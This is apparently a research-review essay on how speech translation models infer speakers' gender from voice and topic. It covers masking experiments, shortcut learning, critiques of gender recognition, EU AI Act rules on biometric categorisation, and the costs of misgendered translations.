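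*The Unheard Alternative* also tested a larger English-to-Spanish Conformer model, trained on more data, which got 53% of women's words and 70% of men's words right. The researchers then masked 10% of the spectrogram. Among the words that still appeared in the translation, in either gender, about half of the feminine ones had become masculine, and a little over 40% of the masculine ones had become feminine. Masking can therefore change the gender of translated words in a model that learned from more than TED talks, but the researchers did not test whether this model also relies on formants and "I".

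The samples are small. Of the few hundred words in each language, only about 130 to 180 changed gender in the Transformer's translations, so the percentages for "I" have a margin of error of seven to nine points. The results are similar in Spanish, French and Italian, but these languages are closely related and mark gender in much the same way. The method compares only a masculine form with a feminine one, so it can't show what would lead a model to avoid gender.

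Masking may also produce audio unlike anything in the model's training data. Fucci and colleagues respond that many speech models train on partly masked recordings, with the hidden parts set to the same average value. But that training usually hides a few large blocks, such as the one band of frequencies and one stretch of time hidden in their own speech recognition setup. The heat maps come from runs that hide about half of the recording in thousands of small, irregular pieces. The later test partly makes up for this by checking the heat maps on less damaged audio, with at most 20% masked.

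Newer speech models may handle the voice differently. Liu and colleagues tested five, and the worst named the wrong gender in 90% of cases when a synthetic voice talked about a subject stereotypical of the other gender, compared with 2% when voice and subject matched. But naming a speaker's gender is a different task from choosing between "diventata" and "diventato", and the study tested translation only into English, where first-person sentences rarely require a gendered form.

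## When the voice is a shortcut

Some direct models use the speaker's voice to choose between "nata" and "nato". Whether they should do so depends partly on whether the voice is a shortcut, the machine learning term for a rule that usually gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

### Shortcuts, proxies and spurious correlations

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it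 had learned to tell them apart by position instead of shape.

Ordinary testing could not have exposed this shortcut. Developers usually split one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set, so a coincidence in one also appears in the other. To find a shortcut, they need test data in which the coincidence does not hold, such as a moon where a star usually appears.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation in the data spurious if it links the thing to be predicted with a feature that isn't relevant to the task. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation.

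A proxy is a variable that stands in for another, as a zip code can stand in for race in lending. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, treats this as a matter of degree, depending on how accurately one variable can recreate the other. A model may not use a proxy that is available to it, and a model that does may be right to, because a proxy can also be legitimate evidence. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, point out that breast cancer is more common in women, so a diagnostic model that ignored sex might perform worse.

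The voice is clearly a proxy for the form a speaker wants. It's harder to say whether the correlation between them is spurious, because researchers judge this in several ways. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers. Only 12 used the statistical meaning, in which a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal. In 126, the objection was that the correlation fails on new data; in 104, that it is irrelevant to the task; in 80, that it is harmful; and in 53, that a person wouldn't use it. Some papers fall into more than one group.

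These standards give different answers about whether the voice is a shortcut. Surgery for Reinke's oedema raises a woman's pitch without changing the grammatical gender she wants used for her, so the link between voice and gendered forms isn't causal. The link also fails for some speakers, and the failures can harm them. But people use it too, and will usually guess a stranger's gender from their voice on the phone.

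### Is the voice a shortcut?

The argument that it is has four premises:

1. The correct form is the one the speaker wants.
2. In the training data, the voice predicts that form.
3. Some models use the voice to choose the form.
4. The prediction fails for identifiable groups of speakers.

If all four are true, these models follow a rule that works on ordinary test data but fails when the correlation doesn't hold, which is what Geirhos and colleagues mean by a shortcut.

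Researchers disagree about whether a system should aim to follow the speaker's wishes. *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation* holds that it should, and argues that systems should not rely on "potentially misleading vocal traits". *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) allows a system either to infer the speaker's gender from the audio or to learn it from the speaker. Liu and colleagues write that a faithful system "should treat a speaker as who they sound like", although they also say they don't endorse classifying gender by voice.

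Ordinary practice suggests that the speaker's wishes come before how the speaker sounds. If a client with a deep voice tells an interpreter that she is a woman, the interpreter will switch to the feminine "nata". Using the voice would not be a shortcut if the goal were to match how the speaker sounds. What counts as a shortcut depends on the intended solution, which Geirhos and colleagues describe as "in the eye of the beholder".

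The voice almost certainly predicts the form in the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that come from how people collect data, and here both contribute. Puberty lowers most men's voices, so the link would appear in any large sample of adults. TED talks make the link look stronger than it is, because very few of their speakers have unexpected voices. More data of the same kind would not help much. Geirhos and colleagues write that even large and varied datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

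Only some models use the voice. The masking experiments by Conti and colleagues are good evidence that their Transformer does, while SeamlessM4T hardly distinguishes men from women. Finding gender information inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. Brown and colleagues found a similar problem with age in medical images. Their model for skin conditions encoded patients' ages and was much worse at detecting acne in older people, who rarely have it. Using age as a shortcut probably didn't cause this gap, because the model's fairness didn't change systematically when the researchers varied how much information about age it kept.

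The same test did detect a shortcut in chest X-rays after the researchers altered the training data to strengthen the link between age and disease. Models that kept more information about age tended to be less fair (rank correlation 0.67). Developers could run a similar test on translation by training versions of one model that keep different amounts of information about the voice, and comparing the results for speakers whose voices do and don't match what is expected for their gender.

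The last premise, that the prediction fails for identifiable groups, follows from the measurements of trans speakers, women with Reinke's oedema and men with puberphonia. The errors are also likely to recur for the same people, whereas random errors would be spread across all speakers. A woman whose voice leads a model to write the masculine "nato" will probably get masculine forms in her next conversation too.

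The argument holds for models that use the voice, but the comparison with stars and moons is imperfect. Every picture showed the shape, which was the right feature, so the network could have learned to use it. A recording of "I was born in Mumbai" doesn't specify whether the speaker wants "nata" or "nato", so a model couldn't learn a better rule for choosing between them from the recording alone. Training on more varied voices could make a model less certain, but to be right about every speaker, it would still need information from outside the recording or a translation that avoids the choice.

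### Is the masculine default any better?

A system that ignores the voice usually defaults to masculine forms, which is much worse for most women than a guess based on the voice. Brown and colleagues would not call such a guess a shortcut, or at least not entirely, because they reserve the word for effects that reduce fairness without considerably improving performance, and using the voice improves performance a great deal.

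Fucci and colleagues reported results for two models: their encoder-decoder model, which uses the voice, and SeamlessM4T, which mostly defaults to the masculine. These results allow a rough estimate of who gains and who loses, assuming that each model treats an unexpected voice as it treats the typical voices it resembles.

| Speaker | Wrong gender with the encoder-decoder model (%) | Wrong gender with SeamlessM4T (%) |
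|---|---|---|
| Woman whose voice sounds female | 21.5 | 85.7 |
| Woman whose voice sounds male | 92.3 | 90.3 |
| Man whose voice sounds male | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| Man whose voice sounds female | 78.5 | 14.3 |

Women with typical voices benefit greatly from the model that uses the voice. Women whose voices sound male, including many trans women, are hardly any worse off, because the model that defaults to masculine forms already misgenders them. Most of the harm falls on men whose voices sound female, such as men with puberphonia and trans men who haven't taken testosterone. The masculine default happens to be right for them, but the model that uses the voice misgenders them. Both models give the wrong form to non-binary speakers who want neither masculine nor feminine forms.

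These figures are only illustrative, since the two models also differ in training and design. But they support using the voice rather than defaulting to the masculine if those are the only two options and the aim is to reduce total errors.

A system's guess at a speaker's gender from the voice isn't reliable enough to treat as settled. An interpreter who was unsure could ask, but a reader of the machine translation sees the same feminine "nata" (Italian for "born") whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. Displaying the probability would help with voices in the ambiguous range, but not with a woman who speaks at 120 hertz, a pitch typical of men, because a model trained on typical voices would give the masculine form a high probability.

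Testing on MuST-SHE also hides the harm this shortcut does, because nearly all of its speakers have voices that match their gender. Geirhos and colleagues describe this kind of unfairness, in which a model does well overall by focusing on the majority but has high error rates for everyone else.

### When the speaker is talking about someone else

A speaker's voice is irrelevant to how words about other people should be translated. The sentences in MuST-SHE's Category 2 contain words that reveal the gender of the person described, so they can show whether a system uses the voice where it shouldn't. In about half of them, the speaker and the person described have different genders. In one, a woman calls the inventor Dean Kamen "one of the great DIY innovators".

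Bentivogli and colleagues tested the same three systems on these sentences. The table gives rough gender accuracy, calculated the same way as for Category 1.

| System | Italian, feminine (%) | Italian, masculine (%) | French, feminine (%) | French, masculine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 76 | 83 | 78 | 80 |
| Direct system | 66 | 83 | 69 | 77 |
| Cascade with gender label | 75 | 84 | 79 | 80 |

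A system that always followed the speaker's voice would get only about half of these words right. The direct system did better, so it must have relied largely on the context. It was still about ten points less accurate than the cascade on feminine words. Its masculine accuracy matched the cascade's in Italian and was only two points lower in French, though it should have dropped as well if women's voices had misled the system about the men they were describing. Bentivogli and colleagues attribute the gap to the direct system's much smaller training set, which better explains why it appears mostly on feminine words.

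The gender label did no visible harm to the other cascade, although they also suggest that it may have misled that system. Their reason is that the system produced slightly fewer correct forms than the ordinary cascade, getting 46.9% of feminine words in Italian right, compared with 48.9%. But it also produced slightly fewer wrong forms, so it used fewer of the annotated words, and its gender accuracy was about the same or a little higher.

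A more direct test would compare sentences where the speaker and the other person share a gender with sentences where they don't. Bentivogli and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their results suggest that the voice caused few errors in Category 2, but don't rule out that it caused some.

Context can be misleading too. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Speech Translation*, Costa-jussà, Basta and Gállego (2020) introduced the WinoST test and found that a direct system produced stereotyped translations in the four language pairs they tested. In those cases, the system inferred gender from the occupation despite the pronouns in the sentences.

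### When the voice and the topic disagree

Liu and colleagues tested the two cues against each other in a September 2026 study. They used a language model to write 90 short first-person passages in English, Spanish and Mandarin. A third were about stereotypically masculine topics, a third about stereotypically feminine ones and a third about neutral ones. None contained a word that showed the speaker's gender. A synthetic male voice and a synthetic female voice each read every passage, which made 180 recordings. Two gender classifiers identified the voice's intended gender in every recording.

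The researchers gave the recordings to five audio models. They prompted each model to listen to the voice, judge "whether the speaker sounds like a man or a woman", and answer "male" or "female". The table shows how often the answer was wrong.

| Model | Voice and topic agree (%) | Neutral topic (%) | Conflict, English (%) | Conflict, Spanish (%) | Conflict, Mandarin (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
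| GPT-4o-audio | 2 | 29 | 100 | 85 | 83 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0 | 3 | 20 | 55 | 50 | 24.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 48 | 55 | 44 | 75 | 1.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 3.3 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 3 | 27 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 3.4 |

GPT-4o-audio misgenders speakers in 90% of conflicting cases, with the three languages combined. This is the study's best-known figure, but one of the paper's captions gives it without naming the model, which makes it look like a result for all five models. The average across the five is about 47%.

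The odds ratio measures how strongly the topic affects the answer. It is the factor by which the odds of "female" rise when the voice stays the same but the topic becomes one step more feminine, from masculine to neutral or from neutral to feminine. Suppose a model calls a man "female" 10% of the time when he talks about a neutral topic, which is odds of one to nine. A feminine topic would raise this to 71% with GPT-4o-audio's ratio, but only to 16% with GLM-4-Voice's. Gemini has the highest ratio but makes far fewer mistakes than GPT-4o-audio, because its error rate on neutral topics is only 3%.

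Liu and colleagues found that the topic influenced all five models when the languages are combined, and that GPT-4o-audio usually followed the topic when it conflicted with the voice. But their conclusion that every model decides the speaker's gender "from the content, not the voice" is too strong. When the two conflicted, Kimi-Audio made no mistakes in English or Spanish, and Gemini was right 80% of the time in English. GLM-4-Voice was wrong so often, even when the voice and topic agreed, that it evidently got little information from the voice.

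GPT-4o-audio called every male voice speaking English on a feminine topic "female". The topic can be evidence of a speaker's gender, but the model gave it far more weight than it deserves. Suppose that nine in ten people who talk about working in a nursery are women. If a speaker's voice alone suggests a 99% chance of being a man, the topic would raise the chance that the speaker is a woman from 1% to only about 8%, so the best guess would still be a man. Besides, the prompt asked only how the speaker sounded.

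The topic also affected pronouns. When the researchers asked for a one-sentence summary using "he" or "she", or the equivalent in the other languages, Step-Audio-2-mini chose "she" in 26% of cases for masculine topics and 86% for feminine ones. For GPT-4o-audio, the figures were 8% and 52%. Both models showed this pattern for male and female voices alike. Kimi-Audio used "she" in 76% to 88% of cases whatever the topic, so not every model defaults to the masculine.

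The study tested translation only into English and kept the first person, so the models never had to choose a gender. A suitable test would translate from English into a language such as Spanish.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether stereotypes changed the voice in which the models replied, and found no reliable effect. But the three open models each have a single built-in voice, so the test could not have revealed an effect in them, just as MuST-SHE could not reveal problems with unexpected voices.

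The samples are small, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size in any one language. Each model was tested on at most 20 conflicting recordings per language, from one male and one female synthetic voice, so an error rate of 20% means about four mistakes. Google has also released newer audio models since Gemini 2.5.

### Does the speaker's voice change other answers?

Another study, *VoiceBBQ* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the speaker's voice affects a model's answers to questions about other people. It converted a written test of social bias into speech. Each item describes a situation and asks a question with three possible answers, and a stereotype might influence which one the model picks. Eight male and eight female synthetic voices each read every description, so only the voice changed.

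The researchers compared two speech LLMs on questions for which the description contained the answer. The bias score measures how far a model leans towards the stereotyped option, with zero meaning no lean either way. Switching between male and female voices changed LLaMA-Omni's score by 4.0 points on questions about gender identity and 5.3 on questions about social class. Qwen2-Audio's score changed by only 0.1 and 0.0. The speaker's voice was irrelevant to these questions, so LLaMA-Omni could only do harm by using it.

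The reason for the difference is unclear. Choi and colleagues had expected Qwen2-Audio to be more sensitive, because its speech encoder trains together with the rest of the system. After seeing the results, they proposed that the encoder dilutes information about the speaker. That explanation conflicts with the probe by Banerjee and colleagues, which identified the speaker's gender from Qwen2-Audio's internal states every time. More likely, Qwen2-Audio keeps the information but doesn't use it for these questions.

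Such tests may not predict how a model translates. Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025), in *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, trained three speech LLMs, including these two, to give stereotyped, counter-stereotyped or neutral answers to multiple-choice questions. The models did this almost perfectly on the test used for training, but only partly on a second multiple-choice test. Effects on longer answers, such as career advice and stories, were inconsistent. Qwen2-Audio's stable answers in VoiceBBQ are therefore weak evidence about whether it would translate "I was tired" as "cansada" because the speaker's voice is a woman's.

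## Why classifying gender by voice is called reductionist

Some critics object to inferring a person's gender at all, however accurate the results. They call it reductionist because it treats gender as something software can measure from a face or a voice. This differs from the criticism that systems use the voice as a shortcut, which is about errors that better training data might reduce.

These critics say such software assumes that gender is binary (everyone is a man or a woman), that it is fixed for life, and that others can infer it from the body. A system can depend on one of these assumptions without the others. For instance, a form that offers only "male" and "female" treats gender as binary but lets people answer for themselves.

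### The assumptions in research on faces and voices

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) took the three assumptions from sociologists' accounts of the traditional Western view of gender and looked for them in 58 papers on automatic gender recognition. This branch of facial recognition tries to identify people's gender from pictures. The papers appeared between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences. The table shows the percentage of papers that relied on each assumption, openly or by implication.

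| Papers | Binary | Fixed | Read from the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused on gender | 92.9 | 71.4 | 82.1 |
| Used gender only to test a general method | 96.7 | 73.3 | 40.0 |
| All 58 | 94.8 | 72.4 | 60.3 |

The figures for "fixed" required the most interpretation. Few papers discuss whether gender can change, so Keyes had to infer each paper's position from passing remarks. One paper, for example, comments on a picture labelled "female": "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" Keyes also judged all the papers alone, and another reader might have counted some differently. The figures for "binary" are more reliable, because most papers either describe gender as two categories or use only two labels.

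Researchers who use such software can adopt its assumptions without noticing. Keyes found 12 studies of human-computer interaction that relied on it, mostly to analyse social media. None mentioned trans people or noted any limits in how the software treats gender. One compared the software's answers with how Twitter users described themselves. The software labelled 82% of users who called themselves by words such as "wife" or "mother" as female, and 86% of those who used words such as "husband" or "dad" as male.

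Speech research has some of the same habits. *Beyond the Binary* (Sanchez, Ross and Markl, 2024) reviewed 107 papers on gender or sex published between 2013 and 2023 at Interspeech, a large speech conference. Of these, 86% treated gender as binary, 74% never defined it, and 80% didn't distinguish it from sex. One paper, for instance, says that the length of the vocal tract depends on the speaker's gender, although vocal tract length is a physical trait. Definitions became more common towards the end of the period, but most papers in 2023 still didn't include one.

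Only 12 of the 107 papers were about recognising gender from the voice. Sanchez and colleagues also didn't count how many papers treated gender as fixed or as readable from the body, so there is no equivalent for speech of Keyes's other two figures. There is still good evidence that speech researchers usually treat gender as binary and often confuse it with sex.

### Recognising gender or assigning it

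Keyes concludes that these systems assign gender rather than recognise it. Trans people's own knowledge of their gender contradicts what others assumed about them. If that knowledge settles a person's gender, software that uses only outward traits has no access to it. Keyes therefore rejects adding trans people to the training data as a fix, and calls a trans-inclusive system that defines people's gender without their consent "a contradiction in terms".

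This argument shows that software can't be the final authority on someone's gender, but not that its guesses are usually wrong. Only a person can say what their own religion is, but a stranger who guesses it from their surname may well be right. Keyes's position therefore also depends on a moral claim, that guessing a person's gender without asking is wrong even when the guess is correct. That claim is easier to accept for a billboard that picks advertisements by gender, one of the uses Keyes discusses, than for a translation that must contain a gendered word.

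### What transgender interviewees objected to

In a second study from the same year, *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people, three of whom worked in technology, about systems that infer gender from images, video or audio. The researchers described possible uses in marketing, security and robots.

All 13 participants had serious concerns. Five rejected the premise, saying that gender is internal and that outward features don't reveal it. One of the technologists added that more categories would not solve the problem. Six objected that sorting people into male and female reinforces a binary view of gender, and four objected that the software would classify people without their consent. Several also feared that governments or employers would use it to find and exclude trans people.

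Two of the interviewees said that strangers usually got their gender right in person but sometimes got it wrong on the phone or in voice chat.

None of the 13 people Hamidi and colleagues interviewed could think of any benefit to those whose gender the software inferred. But the researchers didn't ask about translation, where the speaker wants a result that may have to include a gendered word. One interviewee said the only reason to establish someone's gender is to use the right pronouns, which is close to why a translator needs it. The same person said technology should "just ask". The researchers also acknowledge that the interviewees were imagining these systems rather than reporting experiences with them.

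Keyes tells designers not to build gender recognition at all. Hamidi and colleagues do not necessarily argue for eliminating it, but they want designers to tell people about it and let them opt out.

### Is there such a thing as a female voice?

Hamidi's interviewees argued from their own experience, and the linguist Lal Zimman reached a related conclusion by measuring voices. For *Gender as stylistic bricolage* (2017), Zimman followed ten transmasculine people in the San Francisco area for about a year while they took testosterone. "Transmasculine" covers trans men and others recorded as female at birth who don't identify as women.

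Zimman measured the speakers' pitch and the centre of gravity of their /s/, which is the average frequency of the hiss, weighted by the energy at each frequency. In studies of English speakers, this average was about 4,000 to 7,000 hertz for men and 6,500 to 8,100 for women. The table shows five of the ten speakers, under the names Zimman gave them.

| Speaker | Average pitch (Hz) | Average /s/ (Hz) |
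|---|---|---|
| Dave | 114 | 8,905 |
| Devin | 127 | 9,188 |
| Kyle | 134 | 6,819 |
| Carl | 158 | 6,579 |
| Mack | 182 | 5,921 |

Mack had the highest pitch of the ten speakers and the lowest /s/, so he would count as the most feminine by pitch and the most masculine by /s/. Dave had the lowest pitch and the second-highest /s/. Across all ten speakers, the pitch and /s/ rankings have a correlation of −0.81, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other.

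Mack and Dave are both men, but Mack called himself a "regular straight guy", while Dave described his manner as feminine and "queeny". Dave's high /s/ therefore had more to do with what kind of man he was than with whether he was a man. Zimman concludes that speakers combine many features into a style, and that listeners interpret each feature based on the others. For example, a high /s/ may sound feminine in a high voice but gay in a low one.

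Pitch alone didn't determine how other people perceived these speakers either. By his last recording, Pol had an average pitch of 127 hertz, typical of men, but strangers still took him for a woman more often than he liked. Carl's average was higher, at 155 hertz, yet nearly everyone took him for a man. Appearance must have influenced some of these judgments, although strangers had also mistaken Pol for a woman on the phone.

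Differences in /s/ also show how much of a gendered voice is learned. In *Variability in /s/ among transgender speakers*, Zimman (2017) measured /s/ in 15 transmasculine people, including the group above. All had gone through a typical female puberty and were taking testosterone, yet their /s/ sounds covered the entire ranges reported for women and for men. Zimman also cites a comparison of seven languages that found a difference between women's and men's /s/ only in Chickasaw.

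Zimman argues that the phrase "female voice" is circular, because people use it for a voice that belongs to a woman and then treat it as a description of how the voice sounds. Developers reason in the same circular way if they label recordings by the speaker's pronouns and then describe what a model learns from them as the sound of gender.

Zimman doesn't present these speakers as typical, and most were in their first year or two on testosterone. Among cisgender adults, pitch alone separates nearly all women from nearly all men. The measurements are good evidence against treating a voice's gender as a single scale, but they don't show that voice is a poor guide to most speakers' gender.

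### Does a translation model classify anyone?

Keyes and Hamidi's interviewees were criticizing software that outputs "male" or "female". A translation model outputs a sentence such as "Sono nata a Mumbai" ("I was born in Mumbai", with the feminine form of "born"), so their criticism may not apply to it.

One argument that a translation model classifies gender is that it chooses between gendered forms the way a classifier chooses between labels. If it writes the likelier of the two forms after "Sono", it chooses "nata" when its preference for the feminine is above 0.5 and "nato" when it is below. A gender classifier also calculates a number from a recording and compares it with a threshold. Anyone could use the translation model as a classifier by giving it recordings of people saying "I was born" and checking whether the Italian participle ends in "a" or "o".

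The encoder-decoder model that Fucci and colleagues tested would be a mediocre gender classifier, and SeamlessM4T would be nearly useless as one.

Three main arguments support the view that the model makes only a grammatical choice. First, grammatical gender is a property of words. "The moon", for example, is feminine in Italian ("la luna"). Second, the model keeps no record of the speaker as a woman or a man, and it is trained only to match human translations. Third, it can give the same person different genders in one sentence, as when two systems called a woman "chercheuse" (feminine) and then "professeur" (masculine). A system that had classified her as a woman should have used the feminine for both.

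These arguments show that the model needn't contain a separate step that decides the speaker's gender. But an Italian who reads "sono nata" still learns that the speaker is a woman, whereas the feminine gender of "la luna" is purely grammatical. The inconsistent translation suggests that the model assigns gender word by word, in which case it still classifies the speaker, only less reliably. The lack of a label can even disadvantage speakers, because they could check and correct a label but won't notice a wrong ending if they don't read Italian.

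If changing only the voice, while keeping the English words the same, changes the Italian ending, the model is sorting speakers by voice, whatever its developers intended. The masking experiments by Conti and colleagues come close to testing this, and their results suggest that the Transformer's endings would change. An ordinary cascade's endings would not, so it deserves criticism for giving most women masculine forms, but not for classifying them by how they sound.

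The three assumptions don't fit translation models equally well. Such a model usually chooses between two forms, so it is binary in practice. The assumption that gender is fixed hardly applies if the model translates each recording separately, because a person whose voice changes could get the feminine "nata" one year and the masculine "nato" the next. The criticism that fits best is that the model infers gender from external cues. Calling these cues bodily is slightly too narrow, because a model can also use speech habits that people have learned, such as how they pronounce /s/.

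### Objections and replies

Italian has only two established gender forms, which is a good defense of using two categories in a system that writes Italian, although many sentences can be worded without either form. But this doesn't justify choosing the form by the speaker's voice, because Italian grammar requires a choice between "nato" and "nata" but has no rule that a listener should make it by ear.

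Human interpreters also judge a speaker's gender by voice, at least on the phone. Keyes accepts that people judge each other's gender all the time, and cites sociologists who say that people do so by posture, dress and voice, then justify the judgment by pointing to the body. The difference between an interpreter and a translation system is that speakers can correct the interpreter, who will then remember the correction. Two of the people Hamidi and colleagues interviewed said they were more tolerant of human mistakes for this reason.

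The interviewees disagreed, however, about whether being misgendered by a machine would be worse than being misgendered by a person. Seven thought it would be worse, three thought it would be the same, and three thought it would be better. Some of the seven said that a computer's classification would hurt more because it seems objective. One of the three who preferred the machine's mistake said they would have thought, "Oh, this machine is stupid". A telephone interpreter who guesses a speaker's gender and never checks is open to much the same criticism as the software.

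Researchers need to divide speakers into women and men to find out whether a system fails women, which is another objection to calling the practice reductionist. Without such labels, nobody would have discovered how often translation systems give women masculine forms. But the labels can come from the speakers themselves. Keyes recommends asking people, as do Sanchez and colleagues. Labels can also include more than two options. Common Voice, a large public collection of recordings, offered only "male" and "female" in 2021, but by early 2024 contributors could also choose "transgender", "non-binary" or "don't wish to say".

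Researchers sometimes have a good reason to record how a voice sounds to listeners. If a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with high voices, for example, the perceived gender of the voice may reveal the problem better than the speaker's gender identity does. Recording perceived gender doesn't require the translation system itself to infer gender from the voice. Sanchez and colleagues ask only that researchers say whether they mean perceived gender or identity. A test that uses binary labels can't measure errors for people outside those two categories, as Conti and colleagues acknowledge about their own study.

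Finally, some researchers say they use "gender" to mean a linguistic form, not an identity. Gaido and colleagues define a speaker's gender as the "accepted linguistic expression of gender". This answers the criticism for their labels, because those come from the speakers' own pronouns. It doesn't answer it for a model that has only the audio and must guess the accepted form from the voice. Gaido and colleagues would probably agree, since they criticise categories based on acoustic cues as "biological essentialist".

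### Biometric categorisation in EU law

The EU's AI Act regulates some systems that sort people by physical or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the official text, defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. It defines a biometric categorisation system as one "for the purpose of assigning natural persons to specific categories" on the basis of such data, unless the system is ancillary to another commercial service and "strictly necessary for objective technical reasons".

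A system can count as biometric categorisation without identifying anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *Recital 16*, an explanatory passage of the Act, lists sex among the possible categories. The examples on the Commission's *Biometrics* page include a system that infers customers' gender from how they type and a call-centre system that infers their emotions from tone and pitch, so the voice also appears to count as a source of biometric data. A stand-alone program that labels callers as male or female by voice would therefore almost certainly be biometric categorisation.

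It is unsettled whether the definition covers gender that a system infers while translating, partly because of the word "purpose". The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that sells a direct model as a translator can argue that the model's purpose is to translate speech, not to assign speakers to categories. That argument is much weaker for a cascade with an extra component that detects the speaker's gender from the voice and passes a label to the translation step, because that component's only function is to assign a category.

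The exception for ancillary features can also be read in two ways. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 16 Biometric categorisation*, a feature is ancillary if, for objective technical reasons, it can't be used without the main service, and if the provider didn't include it to get around the rules. Inside a direct model, the choice between "nata" and "nato" can't be used without the translation, so it seems to meet the first condition. But the article requires the feature to be "strictly necessary", and cascades translate without using the voice. A separate gender detector would have trouble qualifying under either reading, because it could run on its own and the company could ask speakers instead.

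The Commission's examples of biometric systems don't include a translator. Even if the definition does cover translation systems, inferring gender would not by itself put them in the Act's high-risk class for biometric categorisation, because gender is not one of the sensitive attributes that EU data protection law lists. The Commission gives this reason in its typing example.

The main consequence would be a duty to inform people, since Article 50(3) requires organisations that use biometric categorisation to tell those exposed to it (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, which published non-binding guidelines on it two weeks earlier. The guidelines exempt some AI-generated translations from the separate duty to mark AI-generated content, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* notes, but that exemption doesn't remove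 the duty to inform people.

The duty falls on whoever uses the system professionally. If gender inference during translation counts, a hospital that translates patients' speech with such a model would have to tell them about it, but a tourist using the same model on holiday would not.

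## What harm a wrongly gendered translation does

If an Italian translation has a woman say "sono nato", the masculine form of "I was born", the harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. Researchers usually distinguish representational from allocational harm. Representational harm is damage to how a person or group appears, for example when language makes women less visible. Allocational harm is the loss of something material, such as a job, money or medical care.

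A product can also work less well for some people than for others, which is called unequal quality of service. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (*What the Harm?*, 2024) and Fucci and colleagues count this as allocational harm because people who get worse translations must spend time or money fixing them. It is the only harm from gender errors in translation that researchers have measured in time and money.

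### A job interview, a medical visit and a set of subtitles

The three cases below are invented illustrations.

An English-speaking engineer interviews by video for a job in Milan. When she says "I was promoted twice", the live captions translate it in the masculine, "sono stato promosso due volte". The interviewers can see her and will probably blame the software, but the captions still present her as a man for an hour, which is a representational harm. If she corrects the transcript before it goes to the hiring manager, she spends time that a male candidate wouldn't have needed to, which is unequal quality of service. If she doesn't, the manager may take the wrong endings for carelessness and reject her for the job.

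Nobody knows how often such an error would lead to a rejection. In *gender.neutral@work.de*, Dörr, Ball and colleagues (2026) simulated recruitment with applicants who asked for either gender-neutral or gendered forms of address. In a preliminary experiment with 248 people, participants more often misgendered the applicants who asked for neutral forms. The researchers found no other sign of discrimination, which they suggest may be due to their convenience sample.

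In the second case, a woman phones an Italian clinic through a translation service. She says "I've been unwell all week", and the nurse reads the masculine "sono stato male tutta la settimana". The nurse takes her for a man and recommends a medicine without asking whether she is pregnant. Respondents to a survey in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) described the same danger for non-binary patients. Using the correct gender would not remove the danger, because a trans man who can become pregnant should get the masculine form, and a nurse who relied on it would still not ask about pregnancy.

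The last case is a trans man whose voice most listeners would take for a woman's. A conference publishes his talk with Italian subtitles from a system that infers the speaker's gender from the voice. The subtitles translate "I was born and raised in Mumbai" as "sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai", using the feminine forms. Colleagues in Italy who know him only as a man can guess from this that he is trans, and he could lose work or face harassment as a result. The subtitles stay online, and if he doesn't read Italian, he may never find out about the error.

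When a translation misgenders a speaker in the first person, the wrong word looks like the speaker's own choice. If a stranger called a man "she", his colleagues might assume the stranger had made a mistake. But if a system translates his "I was born" into Italian as "sono nata", the feminine form, he appears to have described himself as a woman.

### The cost of correcting feminine translations

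Savoldi and colleagues measured how much more work it takes to correct a translation when it refers to a woman than when it refers to a man. They ran English sentences through Google Translate and asked 74 professional translators and 14 high-school students to fix the essential errors. For each translation, one participant made it refer to a woman and a different participant made it refer to a man, so nobody could save time by remembering it.

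Each set had 250 sentences, all containing at least one word that needed a gender. Most came from Wikipedia biographies. The table shows the total editing time in hours and minutes, and how many translations the participants changed.

| Sentences and editors | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Changed, feminine | Changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies with gender clues, Italian, professionals | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 | 83 |
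| TED talks in the first person, Italian, professionals | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 | 58 |
| Biographies without gender clues, Italian, professionals | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 | 70 |
| Biographies without gender clues, Spanish, professionals | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 | 93 |
| Biographies without gender clues, German, professionals | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 | 40 |
| Biographies without gender clues, Italian, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 | 38 |

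The professionals changed 90% of the TED translations to make them feminine and 23% to make them masculine. The feminine versions took them about 16 seconds longer per sentence than the masculine ones. Even when "she" or "he" in the English showed the gender, the feminine versions took 36% longer.

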